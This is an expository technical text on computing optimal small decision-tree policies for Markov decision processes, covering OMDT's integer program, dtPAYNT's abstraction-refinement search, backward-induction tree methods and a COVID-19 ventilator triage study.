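The mixture of AAA and ABB from conservative policy iteration, which takes B with probability α in states 2 and 3, shows this. Its return is quadratic in α, 6 + 4α − 10α², but linear in the visits, 6x(2, A) + 10x(3, A). However, states 2 and 3 must use the same probabilities, so x(3, B) must be the same share of the visits to state 3 as x(2, B) is of the visits to state 2. Setting these two ratios equal requires products of variables, which a linear program can't express.

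The products become manageable if the policy is deterministic, because a few linear inequalities can exactly replace the product of a 0-or-1 variable and a number with a known upper limit. *Future memories are not needed for large classes of POMDPs* (2022) uses this technique to find memoryless policies for POMDPs with a fixed number of periods.

Dolgov and Durfee had already combined visit frequencies with 0-or-1 variables. Their 2005 program, in *Stationary Deterministic Policies for Constrained MDPs*, found deterministic policies under cost limits where earlier methods could find only randomised ones. In the later paper, the delivery company has a budget of 8 and can't afford all three of a truck for 2, a forklift for 3 and a mechanic for 4. Each resource has a variable that is 1 if the company acquires it, and an inequality keeps each action's visit frequency at zero unless the company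 has the resources that action needs. The best purchase depends on the starting state, as the best tree does. The company should get the forklift if the truck starts out reliable and the mechanic if the truck starts out broken.

### OMDT, constraint by constraint

OMDT starts from the dual and adds a tree of fixed shape, in which every path has the maximum number of tests. Smaller trees are still possible, because a test has no effect if the leaves on both sides take the same action. The candidate tests cover every possible threshold of every feature. The program has five kinds of variable:

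| Variable | Values | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| b(m, k) | 0 or 1 | node m uses candidate test k |
| d(s, m) | 0 or 1 | state s goes left (0) or right (1) at node m |
| c(t, a) | 0 or 1 | leaf t takes action a |
| π(s, a) | 0 or 1 | the policy takes action a in state s |
| x(s, a) | 0 or more | visit frequency |

Each node uses exactly one test:

Σ b(m, k) = 1 for every node m

The chosen test determines the side on which each state falls. Before the solver starts, OMDT computes a table side(s, k), which contains 0 if state s goes left under test k and 1 if it goes right. Then

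d(s, m) = Σ side(s, k) b(m, k) for every state s and node m

Since only one b is 1 at each node, the sum equals the right entry of the table. Vos and Verwer note that the table can also hold the answers to other kinds of test. In the board game Orchard, for instance, one could add the test "are there more apples than pears?"

Each leaf takes exactly one action:

Σ c(t, a) = 1 for every leaf t

The next constraint carries the leaf's action over to the states that reach it. If state s goes the right way at every node on the path to leaf t, and the leaf takes action a, then the policy must take a in s:

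(nodes on the path where s goes the right way) + c(t, a) − (nodes on the path) ≤ π(s, a)

The first term adds up d(s, m) for the nodes where the path turns right and 1 − d(s, m) for those where it turns left. If all the conditions hold, the left-hand side equals 1, which forces π(s, a) to be 1. If any condition fails, the left-hand side is at most 0, so the constraint has no effect.

This forces the policy to take the leaf's action but doesn't yet stop it from taking others, so OMDT allows only one action per state:

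Σ π(s, a) = 1 for every state s

The last constraint connects the tree to the visits:

x(s, a) ≤ M π(s, a) for every state s and action a

If the policy takes action a in state s, x(s, a) can be anything up to the constant M; otherwise it must be zero. The tests determine the sides, the sides and leaf actions determine the policy, and the policy and flow constraints determine the visits. So once the tests and leaf actions are fixed, the objective equals the tree's return.

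### Why M = 1/(1 − γ) is large enough

M must be at least as large as any visit frequency that a policy can produce, or the program would exclude legitimate trees. Adding up the flow constraints over all states gives a limit. The starting probabilities sum to 1, and every visit leads to exactly one next state (the end of an episode counts as a state that leads back to itself). If X is the total of all visits, then

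X = 1 + γX, so X = 1/(1 − γ)

No single x(s, a) can exceed the total, so M = 1/(1 − γ) is always enough. No smaller constant works for every MDP. Vos and Verwer consider an MDP with one state and one action that always returns to it, where x equals 1/(1 − γ). They used γ = 0.99 in their experiments, which makes M = 100.

The three-state example has no discounting, so the formula doesn't give a finite number. But an episode visits each state at most once, so M = 1 is enough.

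### The three-state example at depth 1

A depth-1 tree has one decision node and two leaves, and the node can test either x ≤ 1 or x ≤ 2. To match the visits of ABA, the policy must have π(1, A) = π(2, B) = π(3, A) = 1.

Suppose the node uses x ≤ 2. States 1 and 2 then go to the left leaf. If that leaf takes A, the implication from leaf to policy is 1 + 1 − 1 ≤ π(2, A) for state 2, so π(2, A) must be 1. Each state can take only one action, so π(2, B) is 0, and the last constraint makes x(2, B) 0 as well. The flow constraints then require x(2, A) to account for every visit to state 2, so no visits reach state 3 and the return is 6. If the left leaf takes B instead, the same implication forces B in state 1, and the return is 4.

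With the test x ≤ 1, states 2 and 3 now share the right leaf, so the implication rules out ABA, which needs different actions in those two states. The return is 6 if both leaves take A, and at most 4 otherwise. The optimum is therefore 6, and the solver may output either AAA or AAB.

### How large the program gets

Even this example has 21 variables and 30 constraints. The numbers grow with the size of the MDP and of the tree. Frozenlake 4x4, a grid with 16 states and four actions, needs 735 constraints at depth 3, where the tree has seven nodes and eight leaves:

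| Constraint | How many | Frozenlake 4x4 |
|---|---|---|
| Flow | states | 16 |
| One test per node | nodes | 7 |
| Side of each state | states × nodes | 112 |
| One action per leaf | leaves | 8 |
| Leaf to policy | states × actions × leaves | 512 |
| One action per state | states | 16 |
| Policy to visits | states × actions | 64 |

Of its 328 variables, only 56 choose the tests and 32 choose the leaf actions. The other 240 follow from those choices.

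The implications from leaf to policy make up most of the constraints, and their number doubles with each extra level of the tree. At depth 3, the program for tic-tac-toe has 61,239 variables and 218,175 constraints, four-fifths of which are these implications.

### How the solver proves that no better tree exists

Vos and Verwer gave the program to Gurobi, a commercial solver. Gurobi's *Mixed Integer Programming Basics* explains the underlying method, *branch and bound*, for problems that minimise. For a problem that maximises, like OMDT, it works as follows:

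1. Drop the requirement that variables be whole numbers, and solve the resulting linear program, called the *relaxation*. All trees are still permitted, along with many fractional combinations, so its optimum is an upper bound on the return of any tree.
2. If the solution happens to consist of whole numbers, it is the best tree. Otherwise, pick a variable with a fractional value and split the problem in two, with the variable set to 0 in one part and to 1 in the other.
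3. Solve the relaxation of each part and keep splitting. Record the best tree found so far, called the *incumbent*.
4. Discard any part whose upper bound is no higher than the incumbent's return, because no tree in it can be an improvement.

No undiscovered tree can have a return above the highest bound among the remaining parts of the search space. When that bound falls to the return of the best tree found so far, that tree is optimal.

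In the three-state example, the relaxation starts with a bound of 8.67. Its solution gives a weight of 2/3 to the test x ≤ 1 and 1/3 to x ≤ 2, and the right leaf takes A with a weight of 2/3. This solution isn't a tree, but its bound shows that no depth-1 tree can return more than 8.67, so none can return 10. The following table gives the bounds after each split.

| Test | Leaf action fixed | Upper bound |
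|---|---|---|
| not fixed | none | 8.67 |
| x ≤ 1 | none | 8 |
| x ≤ 1 | right leaf takes A | 6 (AAA) |
| x ≤ 1 | right leaf takes B | 4 |
| x ≤ 2 | none | 7 |
| x ≤ 2 | left leaf takes A | 6 (AAA or AAB) |
| x ≤ 2 | left leaf takes B | 4 |

The four cases with a fixed leaf action cover every depth-1 tree, and none has a bound above 6. The method saves no work here compared with trying all six policies, but in a larger problem a single bound can eliminate millions of trees.

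A solver that runs out of time still returns a tree and an upper bound. Gurobi's *MIP Logging* explains that the optimal value always lies between the tree's value and this bound, and that the solver stops once the relative gap between them is below a chosen tolerance. Vos and Verwer counted a tree as optimal when the gap was below 0.01%, so a very slightly better tree could exist.

Proving that a solution is optimal can take much longer than finding it. Gurobi's documentation includes a sample log for a standard test problem unrelated to trees. The solver finds the optimal solution before splitting the problem into subproblems, then examines 313,128 of them before stopping.

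### Runtimes in 2023

Vos and Verwer ran Gurobi 10 on a single processor core with a two-hour limit. At depth 3, Gurobi proved optimality on 7 of the 13 problems on which they compared OMDT with VIPER. The table shows the average time in seconds until the proof was complete.

| Problem | States | Actions | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D navigation | 125 | 6 | 9 | 258 | 315 | 223 |
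| Blackjack | 533 | 2 | 36 | 72 | 408 | 598 |
| Frozenlake 4x4 | 16 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Frozenlake 8x8 | 64 | 4 | 2 | 9 | 98 | 3,134 |
| Frozenlake 12x12 | 144 | 4 | 10 | 349 | timeout | timeout |
| Inventory management | 101 | 100 | 453 | 6,597 | 2,533 | 3,548 |
| System administrator 1 | 256 | 9 | 129 | 5,059 | timeout | timeout |
| System administrator 2 | 256 | 9 | 488 | timeout | timeout | timeout |
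| System administrator, tree network | 128 | 8 | 74 | 4,547 | timeout | timeout |
| Tic-tac-toe | 2,424 | 9 | 2,989 | timeout | timeout | timeout |
| Tiger and antelope | 626 | 5 | 1,695 | timeout | timeout | timeout |
| Traffic intersection | 361 | 2 | 33 | 104 | 1,219 | 5,595 (one run of three) |
| XOR | 200 | 2 | 113 | 43 | 50 | 98 |

At depth 1, the solver finished on all 13 problems, though tic-tac-toe took 50 minutes. At depth 2, it finished on ten. The tree can still be good when the solver times out. Vos and Verwer report that OMDT found good policies within the time limit on 12 of the 13 problems.

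Tic-tac-toe was the exception. After two hours, the depth-3 search had reached an average normalised return of 0.43, compared with 0.61 for the depth-2 search. Since every depth-2 tree is also available at depth 3, the deeper search had missed better trees in its search space.

### What makes the search slow

Vos and Verwer warn that a solver's worst-case runtime grows exponentially with the size of the program, but size alone doesn't explain the runtimes in the table. The solver finished inventory management at depth 3, which has 91,824 constraints and about 10³⁰ possible trees, in 42 minutes, but it timed out on Frozenlake 12x12, which has 6,495 constraints and about 10¹⁴ possible trees.

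A better predictor is whether a small tree can match the unrestricted optimum. A depth-3 tree can do this on five of the problems (3D navigation, blackjack, inventory management, traffic intersection and XOR), and the solver completed the proof on all five. Of the other eight, it completed the proof only on the two with the fewest states.

The reason is that the relaxation allows all leaves to divide their weight equally among the actions. With four actions, every π(s, a) can then be 1/4, whatever the tests are, and with M = 100 the last constraint only requires that no x(s, a) exceed 25. If the visits of the unrestricted optimum stay within that limit, they satisfy the relaxation, and the first upper bound is the unrestricted optimum, as if there were no tree. If a small tree achieves that return, the proof is complete as soon as the solver finds the tree. Otherwise, the solver has to lower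 the bound one split at a time.

*Future memories are not needed for large classes of POMDPs* proves a similar result for its own program, whose relaxation has the same value as a problem in which the policy can depend on the full state. The paper also derives extra constraints that tighten the bound without excluding any permitted policy. These constraints make the linear program larger, so each relaxation takes longer to solve.

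A deeper tree sometimes takes less time for the same reason. On inventory management, the proof took 6,597 seconds at depth 2 but 2,533 at depth 3. Vos and Verwer attribute such cases to the deeper tree's better return, which is closer to the bound.

The size of M also affects the bound. With M = 2 in the three-state example, the program has the same solutions, but the first bound is 10 instead of 8.67. It stays at 10 when the solver chooses a test, and falls only once the solver has also fixed a leaf action. OMDT doesn't use constants like M to trace each state's path through the tree, unlike the earlier program for classification trees on which Vos and Verwer based it. They report that the bounds are much better without these constants.

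Xiong and colleagues blame the way a standard solver splits the problem. It can branch on any integer variable, including the side and policy variables, even though the tests and leaf actions already determine them. The number of these variables grows with the number of states. The flow constraints also link each state to the states that can lead to it, so the program doesn't break up into smaller independent ones.

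Later experiments by other groups confirm that OMDT often struggles with larger models. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran it on 21 models at depths up to 8, with a 20-minute limit. In most cases, it couldn't close the gap. It did well on models with fewer than 3,000 state-action pairs, but on several larger ones it barely improved on the best tree with no tests. Allowing deeper trees often made its results worse.

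Xiong and colleagues ran OMDT for an hour at depth 3. On a 6,825-state model of a wireless network, its normalised return rose from −0.76 after five minutes to 0.99 after an hour. On a 4,093-state model of the FireWire protocol, it reached only 0.05 after an hour.

### A complete, finite model

OMDT needs the full MDP and the starting distribution as input. Every transition probability is a coefficient in a flow constraint, every reward is a coefficient in the objective, and every state has its own variables. If a problem has continuous features, such as blood pressure, the user must first divide it into a finite number of states, and the proof of optimality then applies to that simplified model.

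Many real systems are available only as a simulator or a set of records. Vos and Verwer acknowledge this as a limitation of their method, since imitation methods such as VIPER can learn from a simulator. They also suggest using *factored* MDPs, which describe the transitions feature by feature, to handle larger state spaces.

Andriushchenko and colleagues found that the published software also requires every action to be available in every state, although the mathematics doesn't. To run their comparison, they had to add the missing actions to the models and make each one behave like a random choice among the available actions. They note that this change makes it harder to find a good tree for those models.

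## How can ordinary MDP solvers help to search the space of small trees?

OMDT encodes the tree and the MDP as a single optimisation problem for a general-purpose solver, so the solver must include every state's flow constraints each time it computes a bound. Solvers written only for MDPs can handle far larger models. Storm, for instance, first simplifies the model and then solves its Bellman equations with routines that Volk and colleagues describe as highly optimised. But these solvers produce a policy without limiting its size, and copying that policy into a small tree can lose most of the return.

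Andriushchenko and colleagues use the unrestricted solver differently in their tool dtPAYNT, to compute an upper bound on the reward that any tree in a large set can achieve. If the bound is too low, dtPAYNT discards the whole set without checking the individual trees. This approach is called *abstraction refinement*, which means solving a simplified problem first and adding detail only where the simplification gives a misleading answer.

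### Relaxing a set of trees to an MDP

Any set of candidate trees defines a restricted version of the MDP, which Andriushchenko and colleagues call the *family MDP*. In each state, it keeps only the actions that at least one of the trees takes there. A policy for the family MDP can choose any of these actions in each state, regardless of its choices in other states.

Every tree in the set is a policy of the family MDP, but so are many combinations of actions that no tree in the set produces. Including these combinations makes the set of policies rectangular, so the Bellman optimality equation holds again and an ordinary solver can find the best policy. That policy's value is at least as high as the return of the best tree in the set.

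In the three-state example, four depth-1 trees have a right leaf that takes B (two tests and two actions for the left leaf). State 3 goes right under both tests, so its list contains only B. State 1 always goes left and may take A or B. State 2 may also take either action, because it goes left under the test x ≤ 2. The solver finds V(3) = 0, V(2) = 6 and V(1) = 6. This single calculation shows that none of the four trees returns more than 6.

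### The loop

dtPAYNT describes a set of trees by giving the shape of the tree and a range of permitted values for each choice in it, meaning the feature and threshold at each node and the action at each leaf. It then works as follows:

1. Put the set of all trees of the chosen shape on a stack.
2. Take a set from the stack, build its family MDP and solve it.
3. If the value is no higher than the return of the best tree found so far, discard the set.
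4. Otherwise, ask a logic solver whether some tree in the set produces the policy that the MDP solver found. If so, record that tree as the best so far and discard the rest of the set.
5. If no tree produces it, split the set in two and put both parts on the stack.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the stack is empty.

Discarding a set of trees in step 3 or step 4 cannot lose a better tree. In step 3, the best solution to the relaxed problem is no better than a tree already found, so no tree in the set can be better either. In step 4, the recorded tree reaches the upper bound for its set, so no other tree in the set can beat it.

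The loop also ends, because the number of trees is finite and every split produces smaller sets. A set with one tree is never split, because its family MDP has only one policy and the tree produces it. Given enough time, the loop therefore returns the best tree of the chosen shape.

This is branch and bound with an MDP solver in place of the linear relaxation. The new bound can be looser than the relaxation's. In the example, when the set contains all depth-1 trees, either action is possible in every state, so the first bound is 10, the unrestricted optimum, compared with 8.67 for OMDT.

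The bound can be very weak, for example on a chain of states where one action leads to the next state, all others lead to a dead end, and the correct action is different in every state. Andriushchenko and colleagues use such a chain to prove that the search is NP-hard. A tree that puts two of the states in the same leaf has almost no chance of reaching the end. But the family MDP has a policy that is certain to reach it as long as each state's correct action is still on its list, so the bound stays at 1 and the loop has to keep splitting.

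### Asking whether a tree fits

For step 4, dtPAYNT uses an SMT (*satisfiability modulo theories*) solver. Given a logical formula that contains arithmetic, the solver either finds values that make the formula true or proves that there are none.

The unknowns describe only the tree. Each node has two unknowns, the feature it tests and the threshold, and each leaf has one, its action. A tree of depth 3 has seven nodes and eight leaves, so it has 22 unknowns regardless of how many states the MDP has. By comparison, OMDT's program for tic-tac-toe at the same depth has 61,239 variables.

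The formula combines two kinds of condition. The first keeps each unknown within the range that the current set permits. The second applies to every pair of a state s and a leaf:

if s reaches the leaf, then the leaf's action is the policy's action in s

Whether a state s reaches the leaf also depends on the unknowns. At each node on the path to the leaf, the state's value for the feature tested there must be at most the threshold if the path goes left, and above the threshold if it goes right.

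For ABA and a depth-1 tree with threshold b, the formula contains these conditions:

- State 1: if 1 ≤ b, the left leaf takes A; otherwise the right leaf takes A.
- State 2: if 2 ≤ b, the left leaf takes B; otherwise the right leaf takes B.
- State 3: if 3 ≤ b, the left leaf takes A; otherwise the right leaf takes A.

If b = 1, the right leaf would have to take both B and A, and if b = 2, the left leaf would have to take both A and B. No values satisfy the formula, so no depth-1 tree produces ABA.

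dtPAYNT leaves out the goal states and any state that the policy cannot reach. A tree that agrees with the policy everywhere else earns the same return, so it doesn't need tests for situations that never arise.

Arbitrary choices between equally good actions can still slow the search. If several policies are optimal in the family MDP, the solver may return one that no tree produces, and the loop then splits the set even though some tree produces another optimal policy. The split does not affect the final answer, because that tree is still in one of the two parts.

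### Deciding where to split

The method is correct with any split, but a poor split leaves both parts with the same high bound as before. To choose a good split, dtPAYNT examines why the policy didn't fit.

When an SMT solver finds a formula contradictory, it can return an *unsatisfiable core*, a subset of the formula's conditions that is contradictory by itself. Andriushchenko and colleagues call the states in these conditions *critical*. In their experiments, the core was often tiny and sometimes contained only two state-leaf pairs.

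A formula can have several cores, and some conflicts affect the return more than others. dtPAYNT adds states to the formula in order of their distance from the start and stops at the first state that makes the formula contradictory, so it tends to find conflicts in states that an episode reaches early. Andriushchenko and colleagues tried other orders and found this one the most robust.

The core identifies states that clash, but the loop must also determine which choice in the tree to restrict. It does this with a second query, called *harmonisation*, which looks for two trees in the set that differ in exactly one unknown, such that in every critical state at least one of them takes the policy's action. To match the policy in all of these states, that unknown would need two values at once. dtPAYNT therefore splits the unknown's range so that the two trees end up in different parts. If the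 unknown is a threshold, each part gets an interval.

The two trees are also candidates, so dtPAYNT computes their returns and keeps either one if it beats the best so far. If no such pair exists, dtPAYNT splits on some unknown from the core, but this almost never happened in the experiments.

### The three-state example at depth 1

dtPAYNT starts with the shallowest trees. At depth 0 there are only two, AAA and BBB. The family MDP allows both actions everywhere, so the solver returns ABA, which a single leaf can't represent because states 1 and 2 need different actions. Harmonisation finds the pair AAA and BBB, with returns of 6 and 4, and dtPAYNT records AAA. After the split, neither part has a value above 6, so it discards both.

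The search at depth 1 therefore starts with a return of 6 to beat and eight trees to consider (two thresholds, and two actions for each of the two leaves).

| Set | Trees | Best policy of the family MDP | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All depth-1 trees | 8 | ABA | 10 | split on the right leaf |
| Right leaf takes B | 4 | AAB | 6 | discard |
| Right leaf takes A | 4 | ABA | 10 | split on the left leaf |
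| Both leaves take A | 2 | AAA | 6 | discard |
| Left leaf takes B, right leaf takes A | 2 | BBA | 4 | discard |

In the first row, states 1 and 2 alone cause no conflict, since the test x ≤ 1 separates them. The contradiction appears when state 3 joins the formula, so all three states are critical. ABB and AAA cover them between them. Both trees use x ≤ 1 and take A in the left leaf, and they differ only in the right leaf. (AAA and BBA, which differ in the left leaf when both use x ≤ 2, would also do. The search then takes the same number of steps.)

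Ideally, neither part would allow ABA after a split, but Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that this isn't always possible. Here, each state can still take its ABA action in some tree with A in the right leaf. Only states 1 and 2 now conflict. With x ≤ 1, state 2 goes to the right leaf, which takes A. With x ≤ 2, it shares the left leaf with state 1. After the second split, the bounds fall to 6 and 4 and the stack is empty.

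AAA is therefore the best tree up to depth 1. The search solved five MDPs at this depth without choosing between the two thresholds.

### Shallow trees first

The same procedure works for larger trees, where a good early result lets the loop discard more sets. dtPAYNT runs it for depths 0, 1, 2 and so on up to a maximum depth k, carrying the best tree so far into the next run. If the total time limit is t, each depth below k gets at most t/(2k). With a maximum depth of 4 and a limit of 20 minutes, each shallower depth gets at most two and a half minutes, which leaves at least half the time for depth 4.

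At each new depth, the search first examines trees that keep all the tests of the best tree from the previous depth, so only the new bottom level and the leaves can vary. At the end, it removes any part of the tree that no state reaches and merges any two neighbouring leaves that take the same action.

Because dtPAYNT stops the shallower searches early, it can move on before finding the best tree at those depths. If the final search also runs out of time, the result comes without a guarantee. Unlike an MILP solver, the published algorithm then returns no upper bound with the tree, although one could be computed from the values of the sets it has already split.

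### Random actions

In many models, some actions are available only in certain states. A tree that could assign only available actions would need extra tests to avoid the unavailable ones. dtPAYNT therefore lets a leaf specify any action, and if that action is unavailable in the current state, the policy chooses uniformly at random among the available ones. A leaf can also specify this random choice directly.

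Neither option raises the unrestricted optimum, but randomness can improve the best small tree. dtPAYNT allows only equal probabilities, so it can't produce the mixture of AAA and ABB that returned 6.4. In the three-state example, the random action doesn't improve on 6 at depth 1, though choosing at random if x ≤ 2 and taking A otherwise also returns 6.

The tree becomes shorter, but its reader needs more information. A leaf marked "start process 1" may mean "start process 1 if possible, and otherwise do anything", and the tree doesn't show when the second case applies. Andriushchenko and colleagues reply that the list of available actions usually exists elsewhere, for example in the software that blocks forbidden moves. That is reasonable for a controller in a machine. But a person who applies the rule by hand has to consult both the tree and the list and be willing to act at random, so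 the number of tests understates what that person has to know.

### dtPAYNT against OMDT

Andriushchenko and colleagues compared OMDT with dtPAYNT on 21 models at depths 1 to 8, giving each tool 20 minutes for each of the 168 tasks. Eleven of the models came from Vos and Verwer's experiments, eight from a competition for MDP software, and two were mazes.

On the ten models with fewer than 3,000 state-action pairs, dtPAYNT and OMDT performed very similarly, though OMDT found slightly better trees on two of them, Frozenlake 12x12 and the second system administrator problem. The other 11 models had up to about 10,000 states and 174,000 state-action pairs. OMDT did not find a better tree in any of the 88 comparisons on these models, at any depth. It did about as well as dtPAYNT only on inventory management and, at small depths, on a model of the FireWire protocol. On three of the larger models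 where OMDT's trees were hardly better than a tree with no tests, dtPAYNT came within 1% of the unrestricted optimum.

These results concern the quality of the trees after 20 minutes. Like OMDT, dtPAYNT did not finish its search in most runs, so it did not prove that its tree was the best. The time limit may have hurt OMDT more than dtPAYNT, since in other experiments OMDT's results on one network model improved greatly between five minutes and an hour. However, the actions added to the models to accommodate OMDT left dtPAYNT fewer chances to ignore irrelevant states.

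The comparison also doesn't show whether integer programming is the weaker approach, because Xiong and colleagues published an integer programming method that separates the MDP from the constraints on the tree and runs much faster.

In another experiment, dtPAYNT searched for trees of depth 0 to 4 for much larger models. The table shows a selection of results that Andriushchenko and colleagues published. The fourth column gives the number of states that an optimal policy can reach and that have more than one available action.

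| Model | States | State-action pairs | States with a relevant choice | Time to find the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-stabilising protocol, 20 processes | 1 million | 10 million | 624,000 | 547 s |
| Mutual exclusion, 5 processes | 308,000 | 1.7 million | 2,395 | 103 s |
| FireWire, first version | 212,000 | 479,000 | 376 | 531 s |
| Pac-Man | 853,000 | 1.1 million | 673 | 1,360 s |
| FireWire, second version | 1.1 million | 1.5 million | 1,147 | 3,135 s |

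dtPAYNT matched the unrestricted optimum on the first three. For the first two, a single leaf was enough. Kinská and colleagues explain why in their analysis of a ten-process version of the self-stabilising protocol: it succeeds with probability 1 whatever the policy does. In the other three models, the policy does matter, but in only about a thousand states or fewer. The number of states is therefore a poor guide to how hard the search will be.

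### Where the search stalls

Kinská and colleagues tested dtPAYNT in July 2026 on 38 models, most with 40,000 to 500,000 states. With 20 minutes and 16 GB of memory per model, it produced a tree for only 15. Many of the failed runs ran out of memory. With 128 GB, most of those runs reached the time limit instead.

The test was part of a comparison with their own tool, dtControl2+ε. It was harder than finding the best tree of a given depth, because the tree had to come within a small allowed loss of the unrestricted optimum. If that takes a deep tree, dtPAYNT has to search at a depth where its method requires a lot of computation. A tree of depth 8 has up to 255 nodes and 256 leaves, so the formula has 766 unknowns, and each state that the policy reaches adds a condition for every leaf. Building a family MDP also requires a query for every state-action pair, to check whether some tree in the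 set allows it. Andriushchenko and colleagues themselves name the SMT queries as an obstacle to larger problems.

Kinská and colleagues also found trees that were provably smaller than some of dtPAYNT's. After asking its developers, they switched to a recommended version, which performed better but still had the problem. They suspect an internal time limit or a bug. The time limits for shallower depths could explain some cases. Another possible reason is that dtPAYNT minimises depth, while Kinská and colleagues counted nodes, and a shallower tree can have more nodes. Whatever the cause, the proof for the loop doesn't guarantee that every tree the software returns is minimal.

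### Improving a large tree piece by piece

If a problem needs a tree too large for a complete search, dtPAYNT can still improve parts of a tree. It starts with a tree that exactly copies an optimal policy, which dtControl can build even for large models. dtPAYNT then selects a subtree, keeps every test and action outside it fixed, and searches for a smaller replacement. Only the actions in states that reach the subtree can change, so the search is much smaller. If the replacement keeps the return of the whole tree within an allowed loss, dtPAYNT swaps it in and moves on to another subtree.

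The method judges each candidate subtree by the return of the complete policy, so it avoids the main error of the restricted greedy step, which relied on the old policy's values and visits. In a model of a shared communication channel with 1.5 million states, dtPAYNT examined 34 subtrees in half an hour and replaced 24 of them. This reduced the tree from 236 tests to 22, and Andriushchenko and colleagues report that the final tree achieved 99.5% of the optimal performance. A direct search with dtPAYNT had failed to find a good small tree for this model.

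*Symbiotic Local Search for Small Decision Tree Policies in MDPs* (Andriushchenko, Ceska and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea into a separate tool, dtNESt. It alternates between dtControl, which learns a tree from a policy, and dtPAYNT, which shrinks the subtrees, and passes the improved result back to both. In tests by Kinská and colleagues, dtNESt timed out on only one of the 38 models, but it ended with internal errors on several others, and on most of them once they allowed a loss. When it finished with a loss allowed, its tree was sometimes larger than the one it found with no loss allowed.

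dtNESt does not guarantee that the tree as a whole is optimal. Even if every subtree is the best possible given the rest, a different test near the root might allow a much smaller tree.

The three-state example shows how this happens. Suppose that two-thirds of episodes start in state 2 and the rest in state 1, and that the user accepts a loss of up to 2. The optimal policy ABA returns 10 and needs two tests, x ≤ 1 at the root and x ≤ 2 below it. Replacing the lower test with a leaf gives either AAA, which returns 6, or ABB, which returns 0. Both policies lose more than 2, so the local search keeps the lower test. But BBA returns 8, which is within the limit, and needs only the test x ≤ 2. The search would have to change the root to find it.

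In a tree this small, dtPAYNT could treat the whole tree as the subtree. In the experiment with 1.5 million states, the initial tree had 19 levels, and the search considered subtrees of depth at most 7. Relearning the tree with dtControl can change the tests near the root, but it is not guaranteed to lead to the best small tree, and a user has no bound on how much better that tree might be.

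## Can policy iteration be adapted so that each step returns a tree?

OMDT and dtPAYNT compare trees by their returns, which ranks the trees correctly but makes the search take a lot of computation. Policy iteration takes less because it holds the future values fixed while it chooses actions. Two published algorithms also alternate between computing values and choosing actions, but they require every step to return a small tree. Grand-Clément and colleagues build a separate tree for each period of a problem with a fixed end. SPOT, by Xiong and colleagues, repeatedly improves a single tree that applies at every step. Both algorithms make the search much easier, but neither is guaranteed to find the best small tree.

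### One tree per period, starting with the last

In the last period there is no future to plan for, so Grand-Clément and colleagues start there and work backwards:

1. For the last period, find the tree within the size limit that has the lowest total cost over all states.
2. Record the cost of each state under that tree.
3. Move back one period. The cost of an action is now its immediate cost plus the average recorded cost of the next state. Find the tree with the lowest total cost.
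4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the first period has a tree.

Each round is a single-decision problem equivalent to fitting a classification tree. The user can solve it exactly with integer programming or quickly with a heuristic such as CART.

The recorded costs come from the later trees, so each tree is chosen to work with the trees that will actually follow it. This avoids a flaw in fitting trees to the optimal policy, whose early actions are chosen as if the best unrestricted rules would follow.

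The weights remain a problem. The algorithm weights all states in a period equally because it hasn't yet chosen the earlier trees that determine how often patients reach each state. As written, it does this even in the first period, where the starting distribution is known.

Sakaguchi (2021), in *Estimation of Optimal Dynamic Treatment Assignment Rules under Policy Constraints*, gives an example in which working backwards loses half of the achievable outcome. A patient can receive a treatment in each of three periods, and only the final outcome counts:

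| Earlier treatments | Outcome without the third treatment | Outcome with it |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.2 | 0 |
| first only | 0.3 | 0 |
| second only | 0.4 | 0 |
| both | 0.5 | 1 |

Suppose the rule for each period must be a tree with a single leaf, so it treats either everyone or no one. Treating everyone in all three periods gives an outcome of 1. But the backward algorithm first averages over the four possible histories, three of which never occur under the best policy. The average outcome is 0.35 without the third treatment and 0.25 with it, so the algorithm withholds the third treatment. The best choice is then to treat in the first two periods, which gives a final outcome of 0.5.

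A single test in the last period solves the problem here. The depth-1 tree with the highest total gives the third treatment only to patients who received the first. The algorithm then treats everyone in the first two periods, and the outcome is 1.

*Policy Learning for Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes with Observational Data* (Sakaguchi, 2024) proves that working backwards finds the best policy in the class under a condition called *correct specification*. For each period from the second on, the class of rules must contain one that takes, for every history, the best action the class allows there. Then no state gets a worse action because it shares a leaf with other states, so the weights don't matter. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The depth-1 trees in the example violate it, because the best final rule treats only patients who received both earlier treatments. That rule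 needs two tests, and a depth-1 tree has only one.

Sakaguchi's earlier paper also proposes choosing the rules for all periods at the same time. This approach doesn't need the condition, but it takes more computation.

Errors create a further difficulty when the values come from data. In *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025) study Policy Search by Dynamic Programming, a well-known version of the backward algorithm that learns from episodes starting in a wide range of states. A moderate number of episodes is enough if the class is closed under policy improvement. They prove that without closure, the method can fail to learn efficiently even if the class contains an optimal policy. Errors in the later rules can change which earlier rule is best, and the class may not contain the new best rule.

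Grand-Clément and colleagues give no performance guarantee for their algorithm. They say one seems hard to prove because the best tree policy may depend on a patient's history, while their trees use only the current state.

### Ventilator triage in the Bronx

Grand-Clément and colleagues tested the algorithm on records of 807 COVID-19 patients who needed a ventilator at three Montefiore hospitals in the Bronx, New York, between March and May 2020. Of these patients, 543 died. The hospitals never ran out of ventilators and used at most 253 at once.

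The MDP uses the same decision and review times as New York State's 2015 guidelines. In the simplest version, the state consists of the patient's SOFA score, which measures organ failure, and whether the score is rising or falling. A death costs 100 and a survival costs 1, and both costs grow by 10% for each further period on the ventilator. This increase represents the ventilator shortage, because the MDP models only one patient at a time. If the patient was denied a ventilator or taken off it early, the MDP also multiplies the cost of a survival by 1.5 and divides the cost of a death by 1.5.

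The resulting policy needs only one test per decision. It excludes patients who score 11 or more at the start or 10 or more at the reviews. The state's rules are stricter at the reviews, where a patient with a score of 8 who isn't improving falls into the lowest priority class.

To compare the rules, Grand-Clément and colleagues simulated the spring of 2020 with fewer ventilators. They drew patients at random from the records and applied each rule only when the ventilators ran out. The table shows the average number of deaths over 100 simulated data sets with 180 ventilators.

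| Rule | Deaths | Deaths above the 543 observed |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 585.3 | 42.3 |
| New York State, 2015 | 582.9 | 39.9 |
| Trees from the backward algorithm | 574.1 | 31.1 |
| Unrestricted optimum of the MDP | 568.5 | 25.5 |

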